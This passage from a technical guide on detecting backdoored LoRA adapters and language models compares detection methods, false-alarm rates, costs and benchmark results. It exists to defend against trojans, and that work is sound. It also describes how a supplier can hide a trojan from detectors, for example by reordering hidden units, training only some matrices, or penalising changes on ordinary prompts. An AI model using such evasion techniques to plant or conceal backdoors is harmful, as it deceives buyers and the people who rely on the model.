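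The size of the change matters as well as its direction. A learning rate that raises every score slightly may do no harm, but one that pushes clean models over the alarm threshold will produce false alarms for every supplier who uses it. The builder should therefore count alarms as well as compare the order of the scores. Factors worth testing include rank, training length, the number of rows, the training software and compression. Reese and colleagues warn that pruning weights or storing them at lower precision can imitate or hide the traces of a trojan.

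Lelle's adapters serve as two such tests, although he didn't design them as placebos. His statistic failed both because it varied with the rank and, at 7 billion parameters, with the random seed more than with the trojan.

Lelle suggests measuring each adapter against a set of clean adapters trained on the same base model with different seeds. This might recover some of the lost signal, but the buyer still wouldn't know the supplier's seed.

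A third comparison comes from the 1.5-billion-parameter adapters with too few poisoned rows to create a working trojan. The statistic was 11.13 × 10⁻⁵ for the single adapter with ten rows and averaged 10.85 × 10⁻⁵ for adapters with 20 rows, whose trojans usually worked. The random seed could explain this order, since there was only one ten-row adapter, but the statistic does not measure how well the trojan works. The harmless-rule adapters suggested earlier would be the right control.

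### Trojaned models from other groups

All the models in a population come from one set of scripts and one group's ideas about attacks, however careful the builder is. The last test is therefore to run the detector on models that another group made for its own purposes.

These models have to come with clean ones from the same group, so that the detector can't succeed by telling laboratories apart. The builder also has to remeasure every ASR, and a detector that uses weight positions needs models with the same base. Lelle's public adapters could test a detector for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and PADBench could test one for Llama 2 7B.

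A failure at this stage is hard to interpret because the trigger, payload, data and software all differ at once, so it makes sense to run the single-factor tests first. A success is the best available evidence that the detector has learned something general, but a hundred models from one group may represent only one or two new recipes. Twenty models from each of five groups would be more convincing.

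The builder can use outside models as a clean test only once. Adjusting the detector after a disappointing result and retesting it on the same models gradually turns them into training data. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* ran its final detector on the test adapters only once, and the builder should do the same here.

No reference population can guarantee that a detector will catch every trojan. A trojan maker who knows the detector can try to evade it, and Yan and colleagues note that undetectable trojans are theoretically possible under specific assumptions.

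### How many false alarms to expect

Suppose a detector makes no errors on n clean models. Its true false-alarm rate p could still be above zero. The highest rate that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 50 clean models, p is 5.8%. The table also shows what these rates would mean if one adapter in 1,000 contained a trojan and the detector caught every one.

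| Clean models tested without a false alarm | Highest plausible false-alarm rate | False alarms for each trojan found |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 29 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

A buyer who gets an alarm from a detector in the first row could have less than a 2% chance of holding a trojaned adapter. One false alarm among the 50 clean models would raise the highest plausible false-alarm rate to 9.1%. The assumed frequency of trojans matters just as much, and nobody knows the real one. If it were one in 10,000, every number in the last column would be ten times higher.

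A model hub screening the Qwen family's roughly 200 new derived models a day would get about 12 false alarms a day at a false-alarm rate of 5.8%. If one in 1,000 of those models were trojaned, a trojaned model would arrive about once every five days.

The formula assumes that the clean models are independent. If 50 clean adapters come from ten recipes and the detector always treats adapters from the same recipe alike, the test has only ten independent results. The highest plausible false-alarm rate is then 26%. The result also applies only to recipes like those in the test, so 3,000 clean adapters from one script would give a very precise false-alarm rate for adapters made that way, which few buyers need to know.

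The computing for 3,000 adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model would cost about $1,600. The harder part of a larger test is varying the training recipes, and public adapters can help with that. Even if one in 1,000 public adapters has a trojan, a sample of 3,000 will contain only about three. If a detector flags 150 adapters in that sample, it is almost certainly raising false alarms, and the recipes of the flagged adapters may show what causes them.

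## Deciding between a population and methods that need few or no reference models

The screening method that takes the least computing depends mainly on how many similar models the same detector will examine. Reese and colleagues compare weight classifiers with trigger searches. They note that a weight classifier needs a set of training models that takes a lot of computing to produce, but can then check each suspect with one quick calculation. A trigger search needs no such set but uses a lot of computing on every suspect. A buyer with one suspect model should almost always choose a trigger search or a comparison with the base model, and so should many hubs.

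### The break-even point

Let P be the cost of building a population and training a detector on it, w the cost of running that detector on one model, and t the cost of scanning one model with a method that needs no population. Screening n models costs P + nw with the population and nt without it, so the population is cheaper if

n > P / (t − w)

The formula assumes that both methods work equally well and that the population suits every model.

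For an adapter, w is about one cent, because computing a few statistics takes seconds. The table uses two values of t. A half-hour search, NIST's limit in the April 2024 round, costs $1.37 at the H100 price used earlier, and a 24-hour search costs $66. The table also assumes that an engineer costs $4,000 a week and needs a week for each type of trojan.

| Population for a 7-billion-parameter base | P | Break-even, half-hour search | Break-even, 24-hour search |
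|---|---|---|---|
| The 192-adapter design, with all scripts already working | $150 | 110 models | 3 models |
| 100 adapters from one known recipe, one week of work | $4,050 | 3,000 models | 62 models |
| The 192-adapter design moved to a new base, two weeks of work | $8,150 | 6,000 models | 120 models |
| The 192-adapter design from nothing, 16 weeks of work | $64,150 | 47,000 models | 980 models |

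Labour makes up almost all of P in the last three rows. Cheaper GPUs would therefore favour searching, because they would reduce t but hardly change P.

### A hub with 5,000 adapters and a buyer with one

For a hub that expects to screen 5,000 adapters of one base model, half-hour searches would cost $6,850 in total. Building a population from scratch would cost $64,200 including the scans, so it would save money only if each search took more than 4.7 GPU-hours.

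Later bases cost less because the hub can reuse its triggers, payloads and test scripts, but it still has to train and test new adapters and refit the detector. If that work takes two weeks, each new base costs $8,200 including the scans, and the population is cheaper than searching if a search takes more than 36 minutes. Over ten bases with 5,000 adapters each, the hub would spend $138,000 on populations or $68,500 on half-hour searches. The costs would be equal if a search took about an hour.

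The population looks worse if it doesn't cover every adapter. If half the adapters come from unfamiliar recipes and the hub has to search those anyway, the break-even number doubles. The hub usually can't tell which adapters these are, because it doesn't know what trigger a supplier might have used.

Investigating alarms may cost more than either kind of scan. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of 5,000 clean adapters produces 50 false alarms. If an engineer spends a day on each, at $800 a day, the total is $40,000, nearly six times the computing cost of searching every adapter. A successful search is easier to check than a weight classifier's result, because it produces a trigger that the engineer can put in a prompt, while the classifier produces only a probability.

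Reese and colleagues suggest combining the two, using a weight classifier to flag suspect adapters and a trigger search to check them. Searching 50 flagged adapters would cost about $70. But a trojan is confirmed only if both methods catch it. If the classifier catches 90% of trojans and the search catches 88%, and their errors are independent, the combination catches 79%. When the search finds nothing, the hub still doesn't know whether the classifier raised a false alarm or the search missed the trigger.

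A hub could also use its population to train a language model to describe what an unfamiliar adapter has learned, because the builder has recorded the task, trigger and payload of every adapter. An analyst could check a description such as "adds advertisements to cooking questions" more easily than a probability. This model would need the same tests on unfamiliar recipes as a trojan detector.

A buyer with one adapter would pay $1.37 for a half-hour search and at least $150 for a population. Building a population from scratch could be justified only if the trojan would be extremely harmful. Suppose the adapter has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a trojan, and the population would raise the chance of catching it by ten percentage points. The population would then catch one additional trojan per 10,000 adapters on average. Spending $64,150 to build it would be worth it only if a missed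 trojan would cost more than about $640 million. A public collection such as PADBench removes most of the cost of building a population if it covers the adapter's base model.

### Searching for the trigger or the payload

Reese and colleagues call trigger search arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, especially as models grew. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences, too many to try them all, so practical methods use side effects of the poisoned training to narrow the search.

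BAIT, from a TrojAI team at Purdue and the University of Massachusetts, looks for the payload instead of the trigger. In a model that has learned a fixed payload, each token of the payload makes the next very likely, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token, follows the most likely continuations, and flags the model if the probabilities stay high. On 125 language models, about half of them trojaned, its AUC averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five other search methods that the team adapted to the task.

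The method in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* needs one clean model for comparison. For TrojAI's Llama 2 models, this was the public Llama 2. The researchers compared the two models' probabilities for the first token of a text and kept the 600 tokens whose probability had risen most in the suspect model, about 2% of the vocabulary. They placed each token after a few common opening tokens, had the suspect model continue the text, and looked for at least five tokens in a row with probabilities above 0.9. Finally, they checked whether the same response appeared after small changes to the input, such as capital letters or an added punctuation mark.

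This gave an AUC of 1.0 on the six clean and six trojaned test models from the April 2024 round. A variant that kept 32 candidate continuations at a time scored 0.97, ranking one of the 36 trojaned–clean pairs in the wrong order.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner they built at Microsoft, which relies on trojaned models' tendency to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner gives the suspect model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and generates 510 outputs with different sampling settings. It then collects recurring phrases and tests them as triggers. A real trigger usually makes the answer more predictable and very different from the normal one, and the model's attention to the trigger is low while it processes the rest of the prompt. The scanner runs the model with each of the ten best candidates and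 flags the model if any candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload and flagged none of 13 clean ones, a result compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 21%. The 41 trojaned models differ in size and training method, but they all have the same trigger and payload, so they cover few recipes. The trigger also appeared in half of the training examples, about 1,300 in all, which probably made it easy to memorise. A trojan planted with 25 examples could be much harder to extract.

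Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and a behavioural probe called ICLScan on most of these models. ICLScan puts examples of an invented trojan in the prompt and measures how readily the suspect model copies it, on the theory that a trojaned model picks up another trojan more easily. The table gives the share of trojaned models that each method detected.

| Model | Trojaned models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
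|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The comparison probably favours Microsoft's scanner, because its designers had studied models from the same collection. ICLScan did badly even though the researchers gave it the exact payload. BAIT's time limit matters for the break-even calculation. BAIT's running time grows with the size of the vocabulary, so even a small model can take a long time to scan if its vocabulary is large.

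These methods are weaker when the payload varies. Microsoft's scanner caught five of six models that write insecure code, but the researchers had to run a tool that looks for security flaws in the answers to recognise the payload. A buyer would therefore need some idea of what the trojan does. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed responses and recommends it only as one part of a wider defence. In TrojAI's October 2024 round, no detector of any kind did well on the trojans that add advertisements.

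### Comparing the suspect with a public model

A buyer who knows the base model can look for the trojan in the weight update without training a classifier. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) takes the strongest directions in the update and uses a lens to translate them into lists of words. A lens is a matrix for each layer that estimates how a direction inside the network affects the words the network produces.

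The researchers tested five trojans in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. They trained one of the trojans in two ways and made a second version of each, designed to leave no trace on ordinary prompts, for a total of 12 settings. In 11 of them, the best method ranked a word that named the trojan among its top ten. The researchers knew which word to look for, but a buyer would have to notice it among unrelated words and might mistake one of those for a sign of a trojan.

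The clean controls were trained on the same prompts as the trojaned models, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A related method that searches for the trigger ranked it just as high in the controls as in the trojaned models. The method had found something the model learned to recognise, whether or not it changed the model's behaviour.

A supplier can also hide a trojan from the weight comparison by reordering the hidden units or by training only certain matrices. Comparing the two models' activations or outputs still works in those cases, but it fails if the supplier penalised every change on ordinary prompts during training. No method resisted both kinds of evasion, so a buyer should use at least two.

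Fitting the lens is a small one-time cost for each base model. The simpler of the two versions uses 300 short passages and one backward pass for each dimension of the model's internal vectors. With 2,560 dimensions, this would take about half an hour on an H100, or $1.50. Reading an adapter then costs almost nothing, so a hub recovers the cost after two adapters.

If the base is unknown, the buyer can make a comparison model from the suspect. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) use a form of distillation, training a public model to copy the suspect's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the trojan, because the prompts don't contain the trigger. The researchers then run both models on other prompts and rank those prompts by how much the two models'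 activations differ.

One of their trojans makes a model turn romantic when a user describes emotional distress, so it has neither a fixed trigger nor a fixed payload. The ranking scored 0.75 for this trojan, compared with 0.28 for a random order, on a scale where 1 means all the related prompts come first. A trojan that responds to a rare string was harder to find, with a score of 0.40 compared with 0.17 for a random order.

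The ranking identifies suspicious prompts within one model, but someone still has to decide whether that model is trojaned. It also depends on having test prompts close to the trigger. The researchers deliberately included a few groups of such prompts among their 518, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. That is plausible if the trigger is emotional distress, but not if it is a random string.

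If the prompts average 200 tokens, one training pass for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about five minutes by the earlier formula, and ten passes would cost about $2. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorised poison when they tried Microsoft's approach on one of their trojans, so the two methods may detect different models.

### Setting a threshold with a few models

Methods that don't learn from a population still need a threshold, and a few reference models can supply one. In some later rounds, TrojAI's evaluators released one clean and one trojaned model for this purpose.

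One clean and one trojaned reference model can be enough if the detector separates the two classes widely. Suppose clean and trojaned scores are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their averages are 3 apart. The ideal threshold, halfway between the averages, wrongly flags 6.7% of clean models. A threshold halfway between the scores of one random clean model and one random trojaned model wrongly flags 11% on average. But a single trojaned model can't show how the detector scores other kinds of trojan.

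A larger set of clean models is often more useful and needs no work on trojans. The builder scores k clean models and sets the threshold at the highest score. If the next suspect is clean and comes from the same mix of recipes, each of the k + 1 models is equally likely to have the highest score. The chance of a false alarm is therefore

1 / (k + 1)

If a model is flagged when it scores above every clean reference model, the false-positive rate is 50% with one reference model, 5% with 19 and 1% with 99. Training 99 clean adapters would cost about $50, and scanning them all, at half an hour each, would cost another $136. Public adapters would give a more realistic mix of training recipes, and if a few of them were trojaned, the worst effect would be a higher threshold.

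Clean models alone were not enough to train Xu and colleagues' detector for film reviews. Here, the search or comparison already provides the score, so clean models are needed only to measure how high the score gets without a trojan.

### Matching the method to the situation

The choices below assume that a search takes about half an hour.

| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| One suspect, known base | Compare the weights and the activations with the base, then search for a fixed payload |
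| One suspect, unknown base | Train a public model to copy it, then search for a fixed payload |
| Access to answers and token probabilities only | Search for a fixed payload |
| Access to answers only | Probe for the particular payloads the buyer fears |
| Hundreds of adapters of one base | Search each one, with a threshold from about 100 clean adapters |
| Thousands of adapters and one known attack script | Build a small population with that script, and search a sample for other trojans |
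| Tens of thousands of adapters of one base | Build a varied population to select suspects, then verify them with a search |
| Bases that change every few months | Search, unless the scripts for a population already work on new bases |
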